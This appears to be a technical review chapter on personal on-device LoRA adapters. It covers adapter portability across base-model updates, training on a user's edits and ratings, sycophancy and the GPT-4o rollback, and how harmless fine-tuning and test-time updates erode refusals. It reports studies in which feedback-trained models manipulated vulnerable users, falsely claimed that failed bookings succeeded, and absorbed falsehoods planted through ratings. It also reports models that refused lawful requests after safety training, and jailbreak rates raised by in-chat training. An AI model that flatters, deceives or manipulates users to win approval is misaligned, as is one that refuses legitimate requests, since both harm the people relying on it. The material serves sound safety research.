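On a personal device, comparing today's value with a recent average can also miss slow drift, because the drift moves the average too. Suppose the divergence from the base model rises by 0.01 every night, its usual variation is 0.05, and the average gives each new value a weight of one tenth. The average then trails the current value by 0.1, so the score settles at about 2 and never triggers a reset, even though the divergence rises by 3.65 in a year. Comparing with recent history helps detect sudden changes, but the device also needs a fixed comparison with the base model.

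### When the maker replaces the base model

That comparison changes when the maker ships a new base model. Training fitted the adapter's correction *BA* to the matrix *W*. If the update replaces *W* with *W′*, the old correction may not suit *W′*.

The simplest response is to attach the old adapter anyway. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights. They trained an adapter for each task, simulated a maker's update by training the base model further on general instruction data, and attached the old adapters to the result. On Mistral 7B, they compared the old adapters with new ones trained for the updated model:

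| Task | Updated model alone | With old adapter | With new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 74.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 75.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics | 15.2% | 41.3% | 35.0% |

The old adapter was never more than about one point worse across seven tasks. It also gave large gains when the simulated update had changed all of the base model's weights. Attaching it took 30 seconds of processor time, compared with about 41 hours to train an adapter for one of the tasks.

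The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing than its results. The paper shows that the difference between the old and new adapters is tiny compared with the full weight matrices, which were 79 to 194 times as large. But the difference should be compared with the size of the adapter itself, because an adapter is normally tiny compared with the full matrix, and the same argument would justify leaving it out altogether.

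The results also cover only a single update. In *CAR-LoRA*, Khan, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied four simulated updates in a row to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on commonsense questions. The score of an ordinary LoRA adapter fell from 68.7 per cent to 65.2, 61.8, 58.4 and finally 54.9, below the 57.6 per cent that the original model scored with no adapter.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The commonsense test has only 229 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points and the loss after one update could be chance. The loss of nearly 14 points after four updates is much less likely to be. *The Blessing of Dimensionality* (Woodring, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, also describes the original PortLLM results as evidence of short-term portability.

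CAR-LoRA trains adapters to keep working after such changes. At each stage of training, it compresses the frozen base model in a randomly chosen way, for example by rounding its weights to 4 or 8 bits or by removing rows and columns. The adapter learns to work with many slightly different versions of the same model. Over the four updates, its accuracy fell only from 68.8 to 68.2 per cent. Training took 20 passes over the data instead of 5, which is a lot of computation for a phone and might cause over-fitting when the data is only a handful of Ana's messages.

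The same paper suggests that a maker can make an adapter less accurate by compressing the base model differently, even without retraining it. Khan and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter at full precision. Its accuracy fell from 68.7 per cent to 59.0 per cent when they used it on an 8-bit version of the same model, and to 54.3 per cent on a 4-bit version. Adapters trained on the compressed model did not have this problem. A device should therefore train its adapter on the exact version of the model it runs, and treat a change in compression as a new base model.

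An entirely new model is a harder case. Its matrices may have different dimensions, in which case the old adapter can't be attached. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) derives conditions under which adapters trained for the same task on different base models are nearly at right angles to each other. The old adapter's directions would then have almost nothing in common with those the new model needs. As *LoRA-X* points out, the usual solution is to retrain the adapter, which requires the original data or a good substitute.

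Ramp Labs, a company laboratory, describes a method called PorTAL that reduces retraining. It learns a description of a task that doesn't depend on the model, then fits a small connecting part for each new model. Ramp Labs reports that PorTAL recovered about 98 per cent of LoRA's improvement on one new model and 94 per cent on another. These adapters were for tasks, not for individual people.

None of these experiments ran on a phone or measured whether a person's style survives an update. When a new base model arrives, the device should start with the adapter switched off, recompute its reference results, and try the old adapter on messages that Ana wrote but the device never trained on. If the old adapter doesn't beat the new model alone, or if it fails the safety prompts, the device can retrain from saved messages. The old adapter copies are then little use for rollback unless the device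 also keeps the old base model, which might take up another 3.2 gigabytes on a phone.

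## Learning from ratings, edits and replies

Comparing an adapter with the base model shows how far the adapter has moved, but not whether Ana wanted it to. The device has to infer that from her reactions to its drafts, and different reactions mean different things. Suppose it drafts a message telling a tenant that a plumber will come next week. Ana changes "next week" to "Tuesday at nine", deletes the greeting, presses thumbs-up, and types "Now one for the neighbour".

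| Reaction | What it measures | How a device can train on it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Text Ana was willing to send | Make the edited version more likely | She adds facts the model couldn't know, or leaves faults in |
| Rating | Approval of the whole draft | Make the draft more or less likely | She approves of flattery, or overlooks an error |
| Silence | Only that she didn't object | Ignore it, or count it as approval | She was in a hurry |
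| Follow-up message | Satisfaction, a correction or a new task | Have a second model turn it into a rating or a hint | The second model misreads it |

### Edits

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from an edit. The simplest treats the edited text as the right answer:

loss = −ln p(edited)

where *p* is the probability under the adapted model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft:

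loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(p(edited)/p₀(edited)) − ln(p(draft)/p₀(draft)) ] )

Here *p₀* is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before training, β is a fixed number, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss falls when training makes the edited text more likely, relative to the draft, than it was under the reference model. The third way is to measure how much Ana changed and train the model to reduce that amount.

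The first two methods differ most when Ana sends a draft unchanged. The first method trains on the draft as if it were a perfect answer, which is how hurried approval made the assistant curt in the earlier example. In DPO, the two texts are then identical, so the bracket is zero whatever the weights are. The device therefore learns nothing, which seems right when Ana has given no feedback.

Misra and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and used another language model to simulate the users. Thorough users corrected everything they disliked, while partial users corrected only some of it. The table shows how much a thorough user later had to change, as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

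| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | E-mails, thorough | E-mails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as the right answer | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models by edit cost | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Treating edits as correct answers worked badly for summaries when users left faults in. DPO did better with users who fixed only some faults, but on summaries with thorough users it did worse than no training. Its models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions. The two combined methods had the best worst-case results. However, each model trained on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, far more than Ana will make in a year.

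An edit may also contain information that the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied a product that drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They estimate that over 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody had mentioned aloud.

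Because those notes were private, Jeong and colleagues made artificial edits to hospital summaries and trained LoRA adapters on them. Accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma 3 4B. The adapters had learned to add the sort of detail a doctor would add, even when the records didn't contain it. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this. Nurse practitioners checked summaries for ten patients and, for nine of them, judged those from the model trained without those edits at least as well supported as the base model's.

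Ana's "Tuesday at nine" is an unsupported edit too, because the plumber told her the time by phone. An adapter that trains on such edits may start to invent appointments. The filter relied on GPT-5.5, which is much too large to run on a phone. A simpler rule would exclude from the loss any name, number or date that doesn't appear in the request or the earlier messages, though nobody seems to have tested it.

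### Ratings and follow-up messages

A thumbs-up comes without a second version to compare. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train on such single ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, give its loss as

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) ), with r = ln( p(answer)/p₀(answer) )

where *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *z₀* is the KL divergence from the reference model. A thumbs-up pushes *r* up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The rating applies to the whole answer, so Ana's thumbs-up also makes the greeting she deleted more likely.

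Follow-up messages are more frequent than ratings but harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the messages in 108 real conversations with chatbots. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and only 61 per cent of the messages it marked as feedback were correctly marked.

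Even correctly recognised praise can be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. When they used KTO to reward answers that users had praised and discourage those that users had complained about, the results were mixed. On a test with difficult questions, the score of Vicuna 7B, an older open model, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations. Mistral 7B improved from −19.0 to −18.8 or 11.7.

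Random mistakes matter less as feedback accumulates. Suppose four in ten readings of Ana's reactions are wrong. Among eight readings about the same habit, the wrong ones outnumber the right ones 17 per cent of the time, but among a hundred they do so only about 2 per cent of the time. Mistakes in the same direction, however, do not cancel out. If Ana approves curt drafts whenever she is busy, more ratings will make the adapter more curt.

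### Training for approval

Training on ratings favours whatever makes Ana press thumbs-up. That is usually a better letter, but it may also be agreement with her side of a quarrel or a confident claim she can't check. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They let Llama 3 8B, already trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users played by language models. After each round, they trained it with KTO on the conversations that had earned especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. The simulated users did one of four things:

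- describe a personal problem and a wish to do something harmful
- ask for a booking, which then failed because of an error they couldn't see
- ask whether to try something risky, such as smoking
- ask a political question that revealed their own opinion

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It also agreed with extreme political views. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

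Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for supporting their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first task with a group of users in which only a few did. Even when these easily influenced users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their drug use and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

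The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed conventional safety examples into every round. This improved the model's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Borderline conversations that passed the filter were apparently enough to teach it this behaviour.

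Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2 per cent of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general reference set on Ana's laptop could miss a similar problem, because the behaviour appears only in situations where it earned approval.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up for advice about risky actions was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users through this kind of training, but they don't measure how often real feedback would lead to it.

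### The GPT-4o reversal

In April 2025, users' ratings helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, the model its users shared, flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

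Before release, the new model did well in automatic tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case shows that users' approval can support a release that the company soon regrets, though the ratings were only one of several changes and how much they contributed is unclear. A personal device would have even less evidence for judging its adapter, since it has no expert testers and its only judge is the user whose approval shaped the adapter.

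### Flattery from notes and flattery from weights

Notes about the user in the prompt may be enough to make an assistant more agreeable, without any training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models with and without such notes. A one-paragraph profile matching the user, placed directly before the question, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens of other text separated it from the question.

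The effect of user information on sycophancy varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from a user's history often increased agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout. Information about the user didn't increase agreement in GPT 5.1 either. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

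The evidence about weights is less clear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found that much of their sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training often had little or no effect on most benchmarks. However, Williams and colleagues' models behaved much worse without a clear change in their benchmark scores, so an unchanged score is weak evidence of safety. Ordinary preference training also differs from repeatedly training a model on one person's approval of its own answers.

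A device that uses both notes and an adapter can separate their effects by asking the assistant the same questions four times, once for each combination of notes and adapter switched on or off. Suppose the assistant wrongly agrees 10 per cent of the time with neither, 17 per cent with only the notes, 15 per cent with only the adapter and 30 per cent with both. Deleting the notes would lower the rate from 30 to 15 per cent. The remaining 5 points above the original 10 come from the adapter, so the device would have to correct that too.

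### Agents that learn from conversation

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent on its user's replies. The agent program, OpenClaw, runs on the user's computer, but the model runs and is trained on a server.

1. After each answer, a second model, the judge, reads the user's next message or the result of the agent's action.
2. The judge votes several times on whether the answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward.
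3. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint, such as an instruction to check a file first.
4. The system computes how the hint would change the model's probability for each likely token, then trains the model to make that change without the hint.

Wang and colleagues had language models play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference it didn't state in its first message. They counted the sessions it took for the first answer to meet the preference three times in a row. With a separate model for each user, the full method needed 15.0 sessions on average. Rewards alone needed 21.1 and hints alone needed 29.4. Mem0 and Cognee, which save notes instead of changing weights, each needed 15.1.

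For one user, training was no faster than taking notes, which Ana could read and delete, though training did keep the notes out of the prompt. The full method was faster, at 10.3 sessions, only when all three users shared a model, so this gain doesn't help someone training a model on a private laptop.

The preferences were also simple. The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, the assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". A model can satisfy the teacher by praising every pupil, and the number of sessions doesn't show whether the praise was deserved.

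### False knowledge from ordinary ratings

Hillel and colleagues studied deliberate misuse of ratings. Their attacker has an ordinary account on a shared model and can write requests and rate answers, but can't write the answers or access the training system. The attacker gives high ratings to answers that contain a chosen falsehood, and the model's maker later trains on everyone's ratings.

The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr 7B, an open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. In a two-option test, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal 5 per cent of the time before training and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. General ability hardly changed, so a broad test would not have revealed the attack.

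Diluting the malicious ratings with ordinary ones gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other things and do little to counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts mostly did not appear with the usual numbers of malicious ratings, and even 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000 produced them in only 16 per cent of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60 per cent of answers. With DPO, the reported effects were 11 per cent in the two-option test and 5 per cent in free answers. These effects look far smaller than those with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call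 them comparable.

### When all the ratings come from one person

On Ana's laptop, there are no ratings from other users to dilute a bad one. If she rates five drafts a day, someone who borrows the laptop and rates 100 in an evening supplies as much feedback as she does in 20 days. But if the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the lack of dilution may matter less than it seems. A bigger problem is that the laptop can't compare her ratings with other people's to spot unusual ones.

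The contractor is in a weaker position than an attacker with an account on a shared model, because he can't rate Ana's drafts himself. He can only send text that may influence drafts she later approves. A successful attack would affect only Ana's adapter and the people she writes to, rather than every user of a shared model.

Separate adapters change Williams and colleagues' result in a similar way. Their shared model had to learn to recognise the 2 per cent of users who rewarded bad behaviour. If Ana is one of them, her adapter gets that kind of feedback all the time and doesn't have to distinguish her from other users. If she isn't, other people's ratings can't harm her adapter. Williams and colleagues expect separate adapters to make the effects worse, but did not test any.

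### Limits on what feedback can change

DPO and KTO both compare the adapted model with a reference model to keep the two close, but this did not prevent the harmful results in Williams and colleagues' or Hillel and colleagues' experiments. An explicit KL penalty has a similar weakness because it limits changes that win approval regardless of why they win it.

Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1. Ana approves 80 per cent of flattering replies and 60 per cent of frank ones, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The base model flatters 5 per cent of the time. If the penalty for departing from the base model has a strength of 0.1, the best model for this reward flatters 74 per cent of the time. A strength of 1 keeps flattery to 7 per cent. But suppose Ana also approves 90 per cent of formal letters and 50 per cent of curt ones, and 20 per cent of the base model's letters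 are formal. The stronger penalty lets that share rise only to 36 per cent, while the weaker one lets it rise to nearly 100 per cent.

Capping the effect of each rating helps against a single strong signal. KTO has a cap built in, because the slope of its loss with respect to *r* is never steeper than β/4. OpenClaw-RL caps the effect that a hint can have on each token. In a separate test on mathematics with software tools, about 20 per cent of answers were cut off for length when this cap was used, compared with 50 per cent without it. Neither cap limits the combined effect of repeated signals, and Hillel and colleagues' attack worked through many ratings that each had a limited effect. A device could also cap the total weight of ratings from one day or on one subject. This would slow the borrower's effect on the model, but it would also slow the model's adaptation when Ana starts her new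 job.

Requiring two signals to agree helps only if they fail for different reasons. If ratings and edits each missed 20 per cent of bad drafts, independently, only 4 per cent would get past both. But when Ana is in a hurry, she may press thumbs-up on a bad draft and also leave it unedited. Several votes from one judge, as in OpenClaw-RL, can share a mistake too. The filter in Williams and colleagues' experiment was a more independent second signal, but the model still learned behaviour that users approved of and the filter let through.

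Feedback that arrives later may be more useful than a second signal collected at the same time as the first. If the model falsely claims that a booking succeeded, Ana might approve the response today and complain next week. The device could wait some days before learning from a rating, and discard it if Ana corrects the matter in the meantime. Nobody seems to have tested such a delay on a personal adapter, and it wouldn't help with flattery if Ana never regrets approving it.

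## How updates weaken safety training

Before shipping a model, its maker trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help defrauding pensioners. Ana's adapter may undo some of this training even if she never asks for anything harmful or rewards a harmful answer, because training on ordinary letters can make a model less likely to refuse such requests.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

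In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two chat models for one pass over public datasets of harmless instructions and answers. After training on one of these datasets, Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that got a clearly harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which is a problem for phones because they have to train in small batches.

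Updates may weaken safety training because nearly every example from Ana pairs a request with a text that fulfils it, which trains the model to comply. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier work that traces the fragility of refusals to the first few tokens of a reply, where the model commits to refusing or helping. If the base model opens with a refusal 95 per cent of the time, and training moves the log-odds by 3 towards helping, it will refuse only about half the time.

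Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that safety could collapse after training on 100 harmless examples, while general ability declined only mildly. They argue that the model keeps its internal representation of what is harmful, but training disrupts the pathway from that representation to a refusal. This would explain why a few safety examples can bring refusals back. LoRA softened the early collapse but gave less protection as training increased.

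Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closest to Ana's situation because they trained LoRA adapters one after another. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks (completing program code, summarising German text and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. The models answered a larger share of 240 harmful requests in every order. On average, the share rose from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama.

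The order of training made a large difference. When Llama was trained on science questions first, that round raised its rate only to 10.4 per cent, but when science came last, Llama finished at 47.7 per cent on average. A maker who tests one round of training on a fresh model may badly underestimate the effect of the same round a year later. The damage also occurs when the task stays the same. Three smaller rounds of code training in a row raised the rates by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

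### When training makes a model safer

Training on harmless data doesn't always weaken a model's safety training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters on four models with one to eight billion weights. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes over the data and less common after that. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave more harmful answers on average than before training. Qwen3 4B's share of harmful answers fell from 27 per cent to 8.5 per cent after training on school mathematics. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model with three billion weights refused 82 per cent of harmful requests before harmless training and 95 per cent after it.

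Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 4B often replied to safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful. Its apparent rate of harmful answers rose to 49 per cent, although the model had mostly lost the ability to answer. The results also depend on the test questions. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

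So a maker can't assume that its own model will or won't lose refusals. But a personal adapter is usually trained for only one or two passes over new messages, the range in which Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety get worse.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is to add harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still far above the 5.5 per cent measured before the training. Doubling the number to 1,000 didn't help, as the rate was 22.1 per cent.

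Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. They used these examples in two ways. One was ordinary training on the supplied answers, and the other was a penalty on the squared difference between the adapted model's and the base model's logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. This penalty works much like a KL penalty measured on safety prompts.

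The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests come from a deliberately difficult set, so the refusal rates are much higher than in normal use.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
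| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and base model's logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks, supplied answers and logits | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the tasks alone made both models refuse fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones. If Ana's adapter changed this way, she would probably see it as an improvement, because the assistant would turn down fewer reasonable questions. Her ratings would then support the change.

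Training on the supplied answers almost eliminated harmful replies, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Ana might get such a refusal when she asks for a lawful eviction notice or advice on poisoning rats in a cellar. If she gives the refusal a thumbs-down and the device trains on her rating, that update will conflict with the safety training.

Task scores hardly reflected the lost refusals or the excessive ones. Mistral's average code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. A device that measured only how well the adapter writes letters would therefore miss both problems. Its reference set needs both requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that resemble them.

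Changing the mixture of harmful and harmless examples helped a little. With equal numbers of each, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but it also answered harmful requests more often, by 1 to 6 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this on only two task orders, so the best mixture is still unknown.

Matching the base model looks like the better choice for a personal device, provided the base model is safe. It kept Llama close to the behaviour its maker had tested, but it also kept most of Mistral's willingness to answer harmful requests. The device couldn't store the base model's logits in advance, because at half a megabyte per token, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take 25 gigabytes. Instead, it would have to run the base model again on the few examples it used each night.

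The safety examples are easier to supply, because a phone's maker has the original safety data and could ship a selection of it. People who adapt an open model rarely have that data, so *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes generating a substitute from the model itself. If the phone trains on eight of Ana's messages a night, one safety example would make up about the same share of the training data as in the experiment, but nobody seems to have tested whether so few are enough.

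### Protecting safety-related directions

Other defences leave the training data alone and correct the adapter. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, works on each adapted matrix after training:

1. It subtracts the weights of the model before instruction and safety training from the weights of the finished model. The difference, *V*, indicates which directions that training used.
2. It builds a matrix P = VVᵀ/‖V‖ from this difference. Multiplying an update by *P* keeps mainly the part that lies along those directions.
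3. It compares the update *BA* with *PBA*. If the two point in similar directions, the update stays as it is. Otherwise, *PBA* replaces it.

The corrected adapter is no larger than the old one, since the device only replaces *B* with *PB*. However, for a matrix with 2,048 rows, *P* itself takes up 8.4 megabytes, compared with about 65 kilobytes for the rank-8 adapter it corrects.

SafeLoRA's effect on accuracy varies a lot. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in school mathematics from 46 to 68 per cent, and the trained model gave harmful answers to 6.9 per cent of safety questions. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers to 2.5 per cent but lost most of the gain in mathematics, scoring 50 per cent. Another version kept the 68 per cent and reduced harmful answers to 3.2 per cent. A maker would have to find such settings by testing, and they may not work on another model.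 When Qwen3 8B was trained on science questions, both SafeLoRA versions gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA and were less accurate.

No one has measured how much of a person's style survives this correction. The difference *V* comes from all the training that turned a raw text predictor into an assistant, which also taught it tone, layout and length. Ana's preferences about these may lie only partly along the same directions, so the correction could remove some and keep others for reasons unrelated to safety. *CSULoRA* (2026) weakens, rather than discards, the parts of an update that fit poorly with these directions. The paper describes the directions as only a proxy for safety and offers no guarantee.

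Other methods use the model's internal activity. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to preserve the internal patterns associated with refusing, and reports better safety than ordinary LoRA after mathematics training, with competitive accuracy. SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety component, raised the refusal rate after harmless training from 95 to 99 per cent in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. But it would do little to stop an owner who wants to remove the safeguards. When openly harmful questions and answers made up 5 per cent of the training data, attacks on the resulting models succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time with SaLoRA and 94 to 96 per cent without it.

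Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results also cast doubt on using a model's internal patterns to check its safety. They measured the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Training Mistral on the tasks alone rotated this direction about as much as training it with supplied safety answers. The similarity to the original direction was 0.737 and 0.718 respectively, where 1 means no change. Yet the model trained on the tasks alone answered 69.6 per cent of harmful requests, while the one trained with safety answers answered only 1.0 per cent.

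### Learning while answering

All of these experiments trained on prepared data. A device that learns during use trains on whatever people type, including harmful requests.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied models that train briefly on a request before answering it and then return to their original weights. They measured how many of 50 harmful behaviours they could get from a model in at least one of ten attempts. When the models trained only on the wording of the request, the average share rose from 4 to 17 per cent with LoRA. When an attacker could also supply the openings of compliant answers as training text, the average share reached 93 to 95 per cent.

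Training on the request alone had an erratic effect. When Antonelli and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma 7B, its rate rose from 10 to 18 per cent after one step but was only 6 per cent after two. The rates of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, hardly changed. The brief training also made some models produce nonsense that began like a compliant answer. A standard judge counted all 50 samples of this nonsense as harmful, so Antonelli and colleagues excluded it from their results.

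Reinforcement learning can cause damage too, even without harmful requests. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used a method in which a model answers a question many times and training rewards the most common answer. They tested five models with half a billion to eight billion weights. Training on mathematics questions alone rarely changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Adding harmless instructions made all five comply more often. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance rate, for example, rose from 4 to 20 per cent, and its mathematics score ended about 15 points lower than without the instructions.

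When Khattar and colleagues added harmful requests instead, most models became safer. They say this is because the training strengthens whatever a model already does most, which for these models was refusing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74 per cent of one set of harmful requests before training and none afterwards. Khattar and colleagues suggest that refusals win the vote more easily because they tend to end in the same words. A purpose-built attack had the opposite effect, raising Llama 3 8B's compliance from about 1 to 45 per cent. Similar attacks on two smaller models got past a filter that rewarded only numerical answers.

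### Identical chats with updates on and off

These tests either discarded each update after one answer or ran the training as a separate process. Feng and colleagues tested a setup closer to a personal adapter, in which the model learns from each message in a chat and keeps those updates for the rest of the chat.

A chat that gradually becomes more harmful can weaken a model's refusals even if its weights never change, because the model sees the whole conversation. To separate this from the effect of learning, Feng and colleagues ran every chat twice. They prepared 100 series of twelve messages, each ending in a different harmful request. In one run, the system answered each of the first eleven messages, then used TLM's method to train a LoRA adapter on the message but not on its own answer. The adapter started empty and stayed in place until the chat ended. In the other run, the system received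 the same messages with updates switched off. The system did not train on the twelfth message, the harmful request itself, in either run.

Feng and colleagues tested four open models with roughly four to eight billion weights. When a model gave one answer to the final request, updates raised the success rate by 10 to 16 percentage points, or 13 on average. When it gave ten answers, and at least one harmful answer counted as a success, updates raised the rate by 16 to 31 points, or 22 on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B mostly withstood the chats without updates, but updates more than doubled their ten-answer success rates.

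An adapted model may already answer the third or fourth message more freely, and that reply then becomes part of the conversation, so the replies in the two runs can differ. The averages therefore include both a direct effect of the changed weights and an indirect effect through the replies. On Qwen3 8B, Feng and colleagues separated the two by combining the adapter from one run with the conversation from the other, and found that much of the harm within the chat came through the earlier replies. With the conversation from the run without updates, switching on the trained adapter raised the ten-answer rate from 67 to 71 per cent. With the conversation from the run with updates, the rate was 80 per cent with the adapter off and 85 per cent with it on.

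The most important result for Ana's laptop comes from a test without the earlier conversation. Qwen3 8B gave a harmful answer to the final request in at least one of ten attempts for 35 per cent of the behaviours with the adapter, compared with 5 per cent without it. An adapter can therefore carry part of the effect into a new chat, even if the user has deleted the old one.

### Changing what the adapter learns from

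Perhaps any training would have weakened the refusals, as training on harmless data did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. To test this, Feng and colleagues kept the original messages in the chat but trained the adapter on other text. The table shows the ten-answer success rates.

| Text used for the updates | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
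| None (updates off) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% | 44% |
| The chat's own messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% | 66% |
| Harmless, same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% | 44% |
| Harmful, different topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% | 48% |
| Harmless, different topic | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% | 44% |

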